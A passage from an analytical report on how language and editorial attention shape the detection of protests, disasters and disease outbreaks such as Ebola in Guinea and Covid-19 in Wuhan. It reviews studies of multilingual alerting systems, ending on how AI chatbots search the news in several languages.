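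Göbel and Steinhardt also found that the odds of international news coverage were about 14 times as high for protests with at least 500 participants as for smaller ones, after controlling for violence and the use of force by the state. Only 4% of the protests were that large. On social media, the odds of coverage were somewhat lower for large protests, possibly because censors removed some of the posts.

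Göbel and Steinhardt had no complete list of protests to check these sources against, so they used public holidays and rain, which should both discourage protest. The social media data contained fewer protests on holidays and on rainy days, while rain had no significant effect in the other data. This supports the social media archive but is weaker evidence about the newspapers, because they reported so few protests that an effect of rain would have been hard to detect.

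Social media may be a fragile replacement for the press. The archive ended in June 2016, when the authorities arrested Lu and Li. Social media is also not always the best source where local journalists have more freedom. Göbel and Steinhardt cite a comparison in Kenya, where ACLED, using local news, outperformed Twitter.

Russia was an intermediate case in the years before 2012. The state had no official censorship, but it pressured media owners and journalists, and many reporters avoided sensitive subjects. *Protest Event Analysis Under Conditions of Limited Press Freedom* (Dollbaum, 2021) compared three datasets of Russian protests from March 2007 to March 2012. The one that drew on three international news services had 1,152 protests, while the two that drew on Russian activist websites had 4,497 and 5,593.

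One of the three news services, BBC Monitoring, translates local news into English, so the smallest dataset already included some translated local reporting. That dataset also left out protests with fewer than 25 participants or without a political aim, which must explain part of the difference in size. The protests it recorded peaked in the winter of 2011–12, when huge demonstrations for fair elections drew the world's attention, while the two activist datasets showed broadly similar trends that didn't follow this pattern. When Dollbaum removed protests with fewer than 25 participants from one of the activist datasets, its trend barely changed. Someone who relied on the international data might have seen that winter's protests as a much more sudden break than they were.

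The activist websites had biases too. One belonged to a liberal opposition network and gave more weight to political protest, while the other was run by left-leaning sociologists and gave more weight to social issues. Dollbaum recommends international news for following large waves of protest, activist data for regional trends, and a wide mix of local sources for individual events.

### Deaths, wealth and shared languages

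Cai and colleagues studied 470 disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020 to try to separate the effects of wealth and language. The 188 disasters came from two databases, one covering many kinds of disaster and the other covering earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher. The 282 attacks came from the Global Terrorism Database, which relies on media reports.

The researchers calculated how many articles one country's outlets published, on average, about each disaster or attack in another. For example, one data point might be British coverage of disasters in Bangladesh. They then tested 47 possible explanations, including deaths, gross domestic product (GDP), trade, distance and whether the two countries shared an official language. They added factors to a regression one at a time, choosing those that most improved its fit, with a penalty for complexity. Because they rescaled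 every factor to run from 0 to 1, each coefficient compares that factor's lowest value with its highest.

In a model of US news coverage of disasters, the coefficients for deaths (3.40) and GDP (0.32) were statistically significant, but the coefficient for a shared language (0.04) was not. The model explained 60% of the variation in coverage. The model for terrorist attacks gave similar results but explained less of the variation (44%).

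Cai and colleagues estimate that a disaster in Nigeria needed ten times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same attention in the US news, and that a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many. English is Nigeria's official language, so a language barrier probably doesn't explain the gap. An earlier study by Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage on US television. In the newer data, whether a country was in Africa had no significant effect on coverage once the model included GDP, which suggests that wealth matters more than geography.

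The researchers also ran the analysis on outlets from ten countries publishing in English, four in Spanish and two in French. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

| Language of the news | Disasters: deaths | Disasters: shared language | Attacks: deaths | Attacks: shared language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.96* | 0.03 | 2.70* | 0.11* |
| Spanish | 3.49* | 0.34* | 2.65* | −0.21 |
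| French | 2.34* | −0.01 | 2.42* | −0.25* |

Deaths mattered everywhere, while a shared language had a small and inconsistent effect. Spanish-language outlets gave more attention to disasters in Spanish-speaking countries, but French-language outlets gave less attention to attacks in French-speaking countries. The French result depends on only two reporting countries, France and Canada, so it may not apply more widely. Wealth had a clearer effect than language, which was significant for attacks in all three languages but for disasters only in English and Spanish.

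This is good evidence that foreign editors respond more to deaths and wealth than to a common language, but much weaker evidence about what a monitor would gain from reading more languages. The "shared language" factor compares the official languages of two countries and doesn't record the language of the first report. The study also included no news in Bengali, Turkish or Tagalog, so it couldn't test whether newspapers in those languages reported events that the English, Spanish and French press ignored. A monitor that reads the local press could find out about a flood even if foreign editors ignored it because the country is poor, not because of its language.

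The way the researchers chose events may also make the gap look smaller than it is. They included only attacks that caused more than ten casualties or were among the three worst in their country. The attack database was built from media reports, so it would leave out any attack that no accessible outlet reported. The smaller events that rarely reach the foreign press were therefore the least likely to be in the study. For disasters with no recorded death toll, the researchers used the average. The first half of 2020 was also unusual because Covid-19 dominated the news.

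Earthquake records avoid part of this problem because seismometers detect a tremor whether or not a journalist writes about it. For landslides, *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German-language news with a disaster database and a model that predicts how often landslides occur in different places. German news also favored some countries and overlooked others, so a monitor that replaced English-language outlets with those of another rich country would still have uneven coverage.

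## The first news reports of Ebola in Guinea and Covid-19 in Wuhan

If an outbreak spreads far enough, the English-language press will eventually cover it. A monitoring system without local-language sources is therefore more likely to detect a major outbreak late than to miss it. Records of two outbreaks are detailed enough to measure this delay: Ebola in Guinea in March 2014, which local media reported in French, and Covid-19 in Wuhan in December 2019, which local media reported in Chinese.

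HealthMap and the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED), two long-running alert services, covered both outbreaks. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) describes HealthMap, which Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, as semi-automated. Its software collects and classifies online news, and analysts correct the results. ProMED depends more on people, with a network of experts who have shared and checked outbreak reports since 1994. The Canadian company BlueDot sells alerts that its software finds and medical experts review.

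### Guinea, March 2014

On 13 March 2014, Sakoba Keita, the head of disease prevention at Guinea's health ministry, announced on state television that an unidentified hemorrhagic fever had broken out and that a government medical team was leaving for the area. Late that day, US Eastern time, the French-language newswire of Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that eight people had died in Macenta, a southeastern prefecture, and that Guinea had already notified the World Health Organization (WHO). This account comes from Leetaru's *Why Big Data Missed the Early Warning Signs of Ebola* (2014) and the GDELT Project's *Early Warning for Epidemic Outbreaks*.

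Coverage in Guinea surged on 14 March. HealthMap's software picked up an article about "a strange fever" from the Guinean website Africaguinee.com, according to Scientific American's *Smart Machines Join Humans in Tracking Africa Ebola Outbreak*. HealthMap sent its first alert on 19 March, and GDELT sent one on 20 March. ProMED asked its readers for information about an undiagnosed hemorrhagic fever on 22 March, and WHO publicly confirmed Ebola on 23 March.

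| Service | First article collected | First alert | Lead time of the alert before WHO's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | 13 March | 20 March | 3 days |
| HealthMap | 14 March | 19 March | 4 days |
| ProMED | Not known | 22 March | 1 day |

Journalists gave two lead times for HealthMap because they started counting at different points. The Associated Press' *US bots flagged Ebola before outbreak announced* (2014) counted nine days from the first article to WHO's announcement, while TIME's *Meet the Bots That Knew Ebola Was Coming* (2014) counted four days from HealthMap's alert. That alert came six days after the Guinean government's announcement.

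GDELT collected the Xinhua article on 13 March but took a week to send an alert. At the time, it could translate only part of each day's news. The article stayed in French, so GDELT's English-language software couldn't detect the references to a hemorrhagic fever that would have led to an alert. According to the GDELT Project (2021), this failure prompted the translation system it launched the following year.

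HealthMap's delay must have had another cause, since its software recognized a French article as a sign of disease on 14 March. TIME traces the alert five days later to a report in the Standard, an English-language newspaper in Kenya, which quoted a Guinean health official on 23 deaths from hemorrhagic fever. According to Scientific American, HealthMap's software rated the importance of news mainly by how many sources repeated it, so a few early articles from Guinea may not have been enough to trigger an alert. GDELT likewise might not have sent an alert that day even if it had translated the Xinhua article at once.

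As GDELT's creator, Leetaru had a stake in this comparison. Other sources support most of his dates. For example, *Automated monitoring of tweets for early detection of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* also reports that the health ministry noted the disease on 13 March and that HealthMap found its first article on 14 March. But GDELT itself is the only source for the claim that it collected the Xinhua article on 13 March.

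Some of the project's conclusions are also too favorable to GDELT. The claim that GDELT "beat HealthMap by a day" is true of the first article but not of the alert. Another claim is that GDELT had been observing a surge in coverage for "more than a week" when HealthMap sent its alert, but by the project's own dates, the first article came only six days before the alert and the surge began five days before it. The subtitle of Leetaru's article is a joke, in French, that the big-data systems don't speak French, which fairly describes GDELT's problem but not HealthMap's.

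Guinea's government and WHO would have learned nothing new from a faster alert, as Leetaru points out. HealthMap's first article reported the government's own announcement. An alert on 13 or 14 March could still have informed neighboring countries, aid organizations and foreign health agencies, but it's uncertain whether any would have acted on it. The GDELT Project concedes in *The Tricky Business of Acting on Live Data Before It's Too Late* that its Ebola warnings went unheeded because too few human analysts were focusing on disease in Africa.

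WHO was slow to escalate its response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak even after it knew about it. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) reconstructs that response from internal documents and interviews. On 24 March, when 79 people had already died, WHO officials recommended treating the outbreak as a grade 2 emergency, meaning one with "moderate public health consequences". In June, a senior official still called it a "sub-regional" issue and warned that declaring an international emergency could look like a hostile act toward the affected countries. WHO did not declare one until 8 August, nearly five months after Guinea had notified it of the outbreak.

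These officials had the information but expected the outbreak to stay small, as earlier Ebola outbreaks had. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola expert at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), went to Guinea in March and came home in May believing that cases had peaked. An alert a few days earlier probably wouldn't have changed such judgments. But Honigsbaum notes that WHO declared the emergency partly under international pressure, so better-informed outsiders might have applied that pressure sooner.

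### Wuhan, December 2019

On the evening of 30 December 2019, urgent notices from Wuhan's health commission spread on Chinese social media. They told hospitals about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, some of whom had a connection to a seafood market. The same day, a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, warned former classmates about the virus in an online group. The authorities summoned him for questioning within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*

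Wuhan is 13 hours ahead of Boston and New York in winter, which has confused many accounts of what happened next. The table lists the main events in order. It includes the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian government service whose analysts review news in nine languages, including Chinese.

| Time in Wuhan | US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, evening | 30 December, morning | Health commission notices spread online |
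| 31 December, about 8:10 a.m. | 30 December, about 7:10 p.m. | ProMED's deputy editor is already working on an alert |
| 10:29 a.m. | 9:29 p.m. | A Chinese news story describes a notice and rumors of SARS |
| 11:30 a.m. | 10:30 p.m. | A GPHIN analyst notices the outbreak |
| 12:12 p.m. | 11:12 p.m. | HealthMap sends an alert |
| 12:59 p.m. | 11:59 p.m. | ProMED publishes its post |
| About 1 p.m. | About midnight | The health commission publicly reports 27 cases |

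The time on ProMED's post has no time zone, but US Eastern time fits the Associated Press account, in which the post followed HealthMap's alert by about half an hour. Because the post is dated 30 December, Valentin and colleagues conclude that ProMED detected the outbreak one day before the official notification. But it was already early afternoon on 31 December in Wuhan, so the apparent one-day lead is almost entirely a time zone difference. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) also quotes an official report from Hubei, Wuhan's province, that gives the same total of 27 cases.

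The report from Hubei also listed seven critically ill patients, and HealthMap's one-line alert mentioned seven people in critical condition, according to the Pulitzer Center (2020). So HealthMap, too, was probably passing on news of an official statement, as it had in Guinea.

BlueDot alerted its customers on 31 December. Its software scanned GDELT's translated records, so in this case GDELT's translations did contribute to an early warning. The GDELT Project's *BlueDot's Alerting System Sent One Of The Earliest Coronavirus Alerts* notes that the alert came nearly a week before the CDC's announcement on 6 January and also before WHO's on 9 January. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*, a 2026 review, still credits BlueDot with flagging the outbreak a week before official alerts. But Wuhan's health commission publicly reported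 the cases on 31 December, and China notified WHO that day, so BlueDot's alert came on the same day as both.

### Which reports the services used

ProMED made the most use of Chinese-language material. A contact emailed its deputy editor, the New York epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack, a link to a post on Pincong, a Chinese-language forum. Colleagues in Taiwan had also told her about discussion on Weibo. ProMED's post reproduced two machine-translated news stories from the Chinese website Sina.

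The translations were clumsy but usable. They rendered the Huanan Seafood Market literally, as the "South China Seafood Market", and garbled the name of one disinfectant so badly that it came with a question mark. A reader could still learn the city, the market, the symptoms and the number of cases. A monitor that had to match the market's name against a list might have failed, but here the city's name was enough.

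Other services found the story in English. Valentin and colleagues list an English-language source for HealthMap's first item. They also report that PADI-web, a French system for monitoring animal diseases, found two articles in English and one in Chinese on 31 December. GPHIN could search Chinese news, but the first item it picked up was a story from the news agency Agence France-Presse with the English headline "China probes mystery pneumonia outbreak amid SARS fears", according to a Canadian government paper published by the House of Commons of Canada (2021). GPHIN's report the next morning also cited the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong.

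An English-only monitor could therefore have found the outbreak by about 11:30 a.m. in Wuhan. The early Chinese story in the table, from the GDELT Project's *What Did Early Chinese Language Reporting Of Covid-19 Describe It As?*, had appeared 61 minutes earlier. A monitor that also read Chinese news could have found the outbreak about an hour sooner, or somewhat more if other Chinese outlets published earlier that morning. One that read Chinese social media could have found it about half a day sooner, because the notices had been online since the previous evening. According to Rappler, Dataminr, a company that sells real-time alerts, says it warned clients on 30 December using eyewitness accounts from Wuhan hospitals and pictures of workers disinfecting the market.

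The alerts were also less independent than they look. HealthMap helps run ProMED's website, and BlueDot, GPHIN and WHO often include ProMED's reports in their systems. GPHIN supplied about 20% of the input to WHO's platform for monitoring open sources, according to the GPHIN External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). If several of these services issue alerts on the same day, they may all rely on the same few articles.

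### How serious did it look?

HealthMap's software rated the urgency of its Wuhan alert three out of five, and its researchers took days to recognize its importance. The alert would have been just as difficult to assess in any language. Clark Freifeld, a computer scientist who works on HealthMap, told Rappler that it's hard to know whether an unidentified respiratory illness is really serious.

Pollack was more worried. The online discussion reminded her of the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed 774 people. In its post, ProMED made that comparison, asked whether laboratories had tested for influenza or the SARS virus, and requested details of the patients and any contacts they had in common. Her advantage over HealthMap's software seems to have been her experience of SARS, since both had access to the same basic facts.

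However, the post wrongly named the local government's transparency as the main difference from SARS, on the same day that the authorities were questioning Li. The health commission's statement also said that investigators had found no obvious spread between people and no infected medical staff. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people and had infected medical staff until 20 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). Even a perfect translation of the statement would have repeated its false reassurance along with the number of cases.

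A GPHIN analyst noticed the outbreak before HealthMap sent its alert, and the news went into a daily report for just under 500 Canadian officials and health workers. It didn't go to foreign subscribers, because they received only a separate product called an Alert and GPHIN didn't issue one. GPHIN had sent 887 Alerts in 2009 but only one in 2019. The review panel found that someone had given an instruction to pause them but couldn't establish who or why.

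Within Canada, the daily report and a special report on 1 January led to action. The chief public health officer informed her provincial counterparts on 2 January, and the next day Canada asked WHO for more information. The government maintains that a separate Alert wouldn't have sped up its response. The government has an interest in that conclusion, but it's plausible for Canada, where officials already had the news. It doesn't apply to the foreign subscribers, who had to rely on other services.

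### Days in Guinea, an hour in Wuhan

In Guinea, the first French report of the fever appeared six days before the English report behind HealthMap's alert. Another English-language outlet may have covered the fever sooner, so six days is the most time that reading French news could have gained. Neither HealthMap nor GDELT gained any of that time, because neither sent an alert until 19 March or later. In Wuhan, the gap between Chinese and English news was about an hour.

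Editorial attention explains this difference better than the language barrier does, since Chinese is no easier to translate into English than French is. Foreign newsrooms were immediately interested in a possible return of SARS in a Chinese city of 11 million people, but not in eight deaths in a rural part of Guinea. Reading the local language therefore seems to save the most time where foreign editors are least interested.

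Much longer delays came before there was any news to translate. The two-year-old boy who was probably the first Ebola case died on 6 December 2013, 97 days before the health ministry's announcement. A local health post raised an internal alert on 24 January, but the ministry made no public announcement for another seven weeks. *Lessons learned for surveillance system strengthening through capacity building and partnership engagement* attributes the delays to a shortage of trained health workers and a largely paper-based reporting system. By March, the virus had crossed into Sierra Leone and Liberia.

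In China, the first officially recognized patient fell ill around 8 December 2019, and hospitals had reported cases to the authorities by 27 December. For *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, in Chinese, for news reports of pneumonia and severe respiratory illness in China from October 2019 to mid-February 2020. Of the 218 reports they found, only two from before 31 December seemed potentially relevant.

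One of these was a newspaper story from 22 November about a patient with severe, unexplained pneumonia who was flown to Wuhan by helicopter. Nobody has shown that this patient had Covid-19. The other, dated 26 December, had a headline about a suspected new coronavirus in a sample, but the link no longer worked. The researchers also found no visible increase in reports of pneumonia, with 11 between October and December 2019 and 12 in the same months of 2018.

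Kpozehouen and colleagues suspect censorship. The treatment of Li makes that plausible, but journalists could also have missed a few dozen pneumonia cases in a large city in winter. A later search can't show whether censors deleted articles or nobody wrote any. A monitor that continuously collected Chinese news might have saved articles before censors deleted them, but these timelines can't measure that possible benefit of local-language sources.

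Both outbreaks are also unusual because they became disasters, so they can't show how many similar reports of strange fevers or unexplained pneumonia came to nothing, or how much time a multilingual monitor saves in a typical outbreak. Measuring that requires a larger set of outbreaks, including little-known ones.

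## A trial of outbreak alerts from English news and from thirteen languages

In *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* (Collier, 2011), Nigel Collier of Japan's National Institute of Informatics compared alerts from English news alone with alerts from news in thirteen languages, including English. He tested both on the same 16 outbreaks from early 2010, including little-known ones such as cholera in Angola. The alerting rules and scoring were also the same, so the added languages should explain any difference in the results. With the added languages, the software detected more events and detected them sooner, but it also raised many more alarms.

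### How the trial worked

The news came from BioCaster, a system that had monitored disease outbreaks since 2006. By 2010 it had access to over 80,000 sources and processed about 9,000 articles a day. Google's online service translated articles from Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese into English. BioCaster then discarded articles that weren't about outbreaks, used handwritten rules to find the disease and the country, and counted the daily articles about each pair, such as cholera in Angola. The alerts used nothing else from the text, so a clumsy translation was good enough if it kept the disease and the country.

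Collier followed 16 of these pairs for 129 days between January and May, or 2,064 days of monitoring in total. He checked BioCaster's alarms against 153 reports from the expert network ProMED, whose messages he excluded from BioCaster's input. Each report counted as one event, so a long outbreak could count as several. An alarm was correct if it came on the day of a ProMED report or in the seven days before it. He ignored further alarms in the same period and counted alarms outside these periods as false.

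### From article counts to alarms

Collier tested five alerting algorithms, which are rules for deciding when a day's count is unusually high. A simple one, C2, compares today's count with a seven-day baseline. It skips the two days just before today, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise the baseline. The score is

S = max(0, (C − (μ + kσ)) / σ)

where C is today's count, μ is the average of the baseline counts, σ is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) and k is a constant, which Collier set to 1. C2 raises an alarm when S is above 0.2. Suppose the baseline counts are 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 and 3, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Four articles today give a score of 0 and no alarm. Five articles give a score of 1, which triggers one.

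C3 adds the scores of the previous two days to today's, unless the count on one of those days was extremely high, and raises an alarm if the total is above 0.3. This helps it catch slow increases. Three days in a row with a score of 0.15 would never trigger C2, but they add up to 0.45, which triggers C3.

Of the other three algorithms, W2 works like C2 but excludes weekends from the baseline because newspapers publish less then. The F-statistic measures how far recent counts spread around the baseline average. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) smooths the counts, giving more weight to recent days.

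Before running all five, Collier removed every day with only one article from the counts. In *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* (Collier, 2010), an English-only forerunner of the trial, he had found that single articles were often reassurances or routine updates. The filter makes sense for reducing false alarms, but it means that a lone article in a Portuguese-language newspaper could never trigger an alert, even if it was the first report of an outbreak.

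### More events, more alarms

Each cell below gives the result for English news, then the result for all thirteen languages. Lead times are the average number of days before the ProMED report.

| Algorithm | Recall | Precision | Alarms per 100 days | Lead time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 7.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 4.0 | 0.53 → 0.56 |
| C2 | 0.42 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 5.1 → 7.1 | 3.1 → 3.7 | 0.48 → 0.51 |
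| W2 | 0.42 → 0.55 | 0.59 → 0.52 | 5.2 → 10.6 | 3.1 → 3.7 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| F-statistic | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 16.2 → 26.6 | 4.0 → 5.3 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| EWMA | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 6.5 → 7.8 | 3.0 → 3.7 | 0.47 → 0.46 |

Collier considered C3 the best compromise. With English news it caught about 80 of the 153 events and raised about 157 alarms. With all thirteen languages it caught about 103 events and raised about 248 alarms, which is about 23 more events and roughly 90 more alarms. Judging by the precision figures, only about 43 of the extra alarms were false. The rest came shortly before a ProMED report, and either caught a new event or repeated an alarm for one the software had already caught.

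The F-statistic caught the most events but was by far the noisiest. With all languages, it caught 87% of the events and raised an alarm about every four days for each outbreak. An analyst following 100 pairs of disease and country would get about 27 alarms a day, compared with 12 from C3, and might soon ignore them. EWMA gained little recall from the extra languages and lost more precision, so it was the only algorithm whose F1 score fell.

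Part of the improvement in recall comes from the scoring. For each ProMED report, an alarm on any of eight days counted as correct, so even alarms on random days would catch many events. At C3's two alarm rates, random alarms would catch about 47% and 64% of events, not far below the actual results. The extra alarms did only slightly better than chance. About half of them fell in a period before a ProMED report, and Collier's figures imply that such periods made up roughly 40% of all days.

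A more sensitive algorithm could also partly replace the extra languages. Using only English news, the F-statistic matched the recall (0.67) and lead time (4.0 days) that C3 had with thirteen languages, but it raised 16.2 alarms per 100 days, compared with 12.0 for C3. The added languages therefore contributed useful information, though their benefit looks smaller in this comparison than in one between C3's English-only and thirteen-language results.

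The sample is also small. The 95% confidence intervals for C3's recall, 0.44–0.59 for English and 0.59–0.73 for all languages, meet at 0.59, and those for precision overlap heavily. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, because the 153 events came from only 16 outbreaks, which Collier chose for variety, not at random. In his earlier English-only study, C3 had a recall of 0.78 on a different set of 18 outbreaks, compared with 0.52 here. The choice of outbreaks may therefore matter more than the choice of languages, although the earlier figure might be too high because BioCaster's sources then included ProMED.

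Collier also looked separately at six outbreaks in Southeast Asia, where he expected Chinese-language news to matter more. C3's recall rose from 0.62 to 0.71, a smaller gain than in the full sample.

### Deeper coverage or broader coverage?

Monitoring more languages could add articles about outbreaks already in English-language news or reveal outbreaks missing from it. Collier found more sign of added articles than of newly revealed outbreaks. About 80% of the articles covered only about half of the outbreaks, and this was broadly true both for English alone and for all thirteen languages. The exceptions were foot-and-mouth disease in China and dengue in Brazil and Bolivia. The Chinese and Brazilian outbreaks got massive local coverage but disproportionately little in English.

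BioCaster had already done poorly on Brazil in the English-only study. It missed a 2008 dengue epidemic in the state of Ceará, perhaps because it couldn't yet process Portuguese, and it missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic in Mexico because it couldn't process Spanish. But English news worked well for some countries where few people speak English. With W2, BioCaster caught 24% of the dengue events in Brazil but all three influenza events in Bangladesh. The international press was probably more interested in bird flu in Bangladesh than in a seasonal disease in Brazil.

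The trial wasn't well suited to finding neglected outbreaks because it included only outbreaks that ProMED had reported. BioCaster also counted articles by country, so the first case in a new province looked like more news about a known outbreak. Collier suggests that news in languages other than English might be more useful for finding new events below the national level.

Schwind, Wolking and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Local Media Surveillance for Improved Disease Recognition and Monitoring*, found much less overlap between local and international sources. For 16 weeks, local staff in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon, Tanzania and Uganda read a few printed newspapers that didn't feed into Google News or HealthMap. They found 87 health events, 71 of which HealthMap had missed. HealthMap found another 236 that the newspaper readers hadn't reported.

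Language explains only some of this. In Cameroon, four of the five newspapers were in French, which HealthMap could process, so the main obstacle there was probably that the articles weren't online. More than half of the 87 events were also risks, such as wildlife poaching or an infestation of bats, rather than outbreaks. In Uganda, newspapers in Luganda and Runyakitara yielded no events, while HealthMap collected 106 reports, mainly about Ebola, Marburg virus and measles. Local-language sources can broaden coverage, but a few badly chosen newspapers may add nothing.

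### Cholera in Angola

Collier went through one outbreak day by day, and it shows how extra languages can both help and harm a monitor that counts articles.

| Date in 2010 | What happened | Result in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | BioCaster finds a Spanish report of 31 cases from late 2009 | False alarm, because the cases were too old |
| 19 February | ProMED reports cholera in Bocoio, citing Angola's press agency | Missed event |
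| 4 March | The press agency reports eight deaths in Namibe province | |
| 6 March | BioCaster finds the Spanish version of that article | Counted as false |
| 10 March | BioCaster finds several Spanish reports of a prevention campaign in Luanda, the capital | False alarm |
| 14 March | BioCaster finds a French report that Luanda's governor wants emergency measures after flooding, to stop cholera from spreading | No alarm |
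| 19 March | ProMED reports the deaths in Namibe, citing the article of 4 March | |

BioCaster missed the English version of the article about Namibe but found the Spanish one, 13 days before ProMED used the same story. The trial gave BioCaster no credit because it accepted alarms only up to seven days early. Collier himself thought the finding should count as correct. The limit also means that the trial's lead times understate the benefit of very early reports.

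The prevention campaign's burst of Spanish articles triggered a false alarm and then entered the baseline, which made later increases look normal. For instance, three articles in one day would trigger C2 after a week with no news. They wouldn't after a week with seven articles on one day and none on the other six, because the baseline would then have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.6. This effect hid smaller peaks on 14 and 16 March, and BioCaster scored better for Angola with English alone.

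BioCaster counted the articles in all thirteen languages together. Separate counts for each language would have kept the Spanish articles from masking the French one, but they would also have split the articles about small outbreaks into counts too low to trigger an alert.

### The reference list and the translations

Using ProMED as the reference probably made the multilingual results look worse than they were. If BioCaster found a real outbreak in a Vietnamese newspaper and ProMED never reported it, the alarm counted as false. ProMED's human experts work in several languages, but their coverage is uneven. *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news* (Rodde, Hammami and colleagues, 2025) notes that ProMED focuses strongly on countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

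Translation has improved since 2010. The only evidence of quality Collier could cite at the time was a comparison in which Google did well on Spanish, French and German, which reveals little about Thai or Korean. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial providers on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. For every major language in the test, including six of the twelve that BioCaster translated in 2010, at least one system gave usable English translations. Only about half of the languages that aid organizations had prioritized, many of them African, had a fully usable translation into English. No system produced even a borderline translation from Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan.

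These ratings rely mostly on automatic scores, and a monitor that only needs to identify a disease and a country could work with worse translations. But it also needs translation quality to be stable. Google's score for translating Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, below the usability threshold of 45 used by Bansal and colleagues, then rose to 59 in 2026. If a monitor misses many Somali articles because of such a drop, their return could look like a surge in disease.

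Better translation also wouldn't prevent false alarms like the one in Luanda. When Collier checked 274 English articles that BioCaster had accepted as outbreak news, about 30% fell just outside his definition, often because they covered vaccination campaigns or gave general advice. BioCaster returned in 2021 after a six-year break with neural translation from ten languages, including Swahili and Farsi, and a modern language model to select relevant articles. *BioCaster in 2021* (Meng, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's alerts still depend on article counts, so it has trouble with articles about a sharp fall in cases.

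### Later tests

Later studies mostly agree that adding languages helps. Unlike Collier's trial, though, none of the four below changed only the languages while measuring both recall and false alarms.

*Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) compared BioCaster and five other monitors on 86 disease events from 2010. Collier and people from the other monitors were co-authors, but two French epidemiologists did the searches. The reference was a weekly bulletin from France's public health institute, which avoids the dependence on ProMED. About 53% of the monitors' first reports came from English sources. Monitors were 21% more likely to detect an event early and independently of one another when the source was in a language other than English, Spanish or French (95% confidence interval 1%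 to 44%). Monitors with human analysts were 53% more likely to do so than automated ones, so human judgment seems to have mattered more than language.

Rodde and colleagues tested English-language search terms alone, using articles from 2018 and 2019 in PADI-web, the French monitor for animal diseases. The odds that a given source would report a bird flu outbreak were 1.76 times as high if English was an official language of the affected country. They found no such effect for African swine fever, but only 4 of the 277 swine fever outbreaks were in English-speaking countries, far too few for a useful comparison. Every outbreak in the data had appeared in at least one English article, so the study can't be used to estimate how many outbreaks never appeared in English-language news.

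The largest reported gain comes from Nigeria. In *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*, Kolawole, Quigley and colleagues (2026) expanded the monitor EPIWATCH with 115 search terms in Nigerian Pidgin, which over 75 million people use. By their count, it collected 112 outbreak reports in March 2024, 315% more than the March median of 27 for earlier years.

This greatly overstates how much the new terms could have contributed. The study's March totals were 9 in 2018, 6 in 2019, 42 in 2021, 96 in 2022 and 72 in 2023, so reports were already increasing before the change. The median of those five totals is 42, not 27, and the 2024 total is only 17% higher than the 2022 total. Real outbreaks also vary from year to year. Kolawole and colleagues suggest that a future study search the same period with and without the Pidgin terms, which would be much more informative.

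Newer language technology may reduce the need for translation. In *SPEED++*, Parekh, Kwan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognize mentions of infections, symptoms and similar events in social media posts in English, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. They then ran it on Chinese posts from Weibo, although this training had included no Chinese examples. It warned of Covid-19 by 30 December 2019, the day the Wuhan health commission's notices spread online. The model was therefore about as fast as an attentive Chinese reader, but it could do the same in dozens of languages.

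The software's accuracy varied between languages. In a stricter test, where it was trained only on English posts about Covid-19, the best version had an F1 score of 67 out of 100 for English posts about dengue and 39 for Japanese ones. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the software often produces false positives. They also tested its Chinese warnings only on the five weeks around the start of a known pandemic, so the test can't show how often it would raise the same alarm in an ordinary flu season.

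## AI chatbots that search the news in six languages

Some event monitors, including the OECD's, use language models to classify articles they have already collected. A chatbot with web search also has to find the articles, and it searches only when someone asks a question. It may read Hindi well but still miss a Hindi article because the search didn't return it. In a large test in February 2026, six chatbots answered questions about the day's news in six languages, and all six did worst in Hindi.

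### From a question to an answer

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this process using conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbot first decides whether to search. When the researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company, GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A chatbot that doesn't search relies on its training data, which can't include the latest news.

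If the chatbot does search, it turns the question into short queries. Grok wrote an average of 4.6 per prompt and Claude wrote 1.8. A search engine then returns a list of pages, which the chatbot may use to write more specific queries. These lists depend heavily on which company made the chatbot. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

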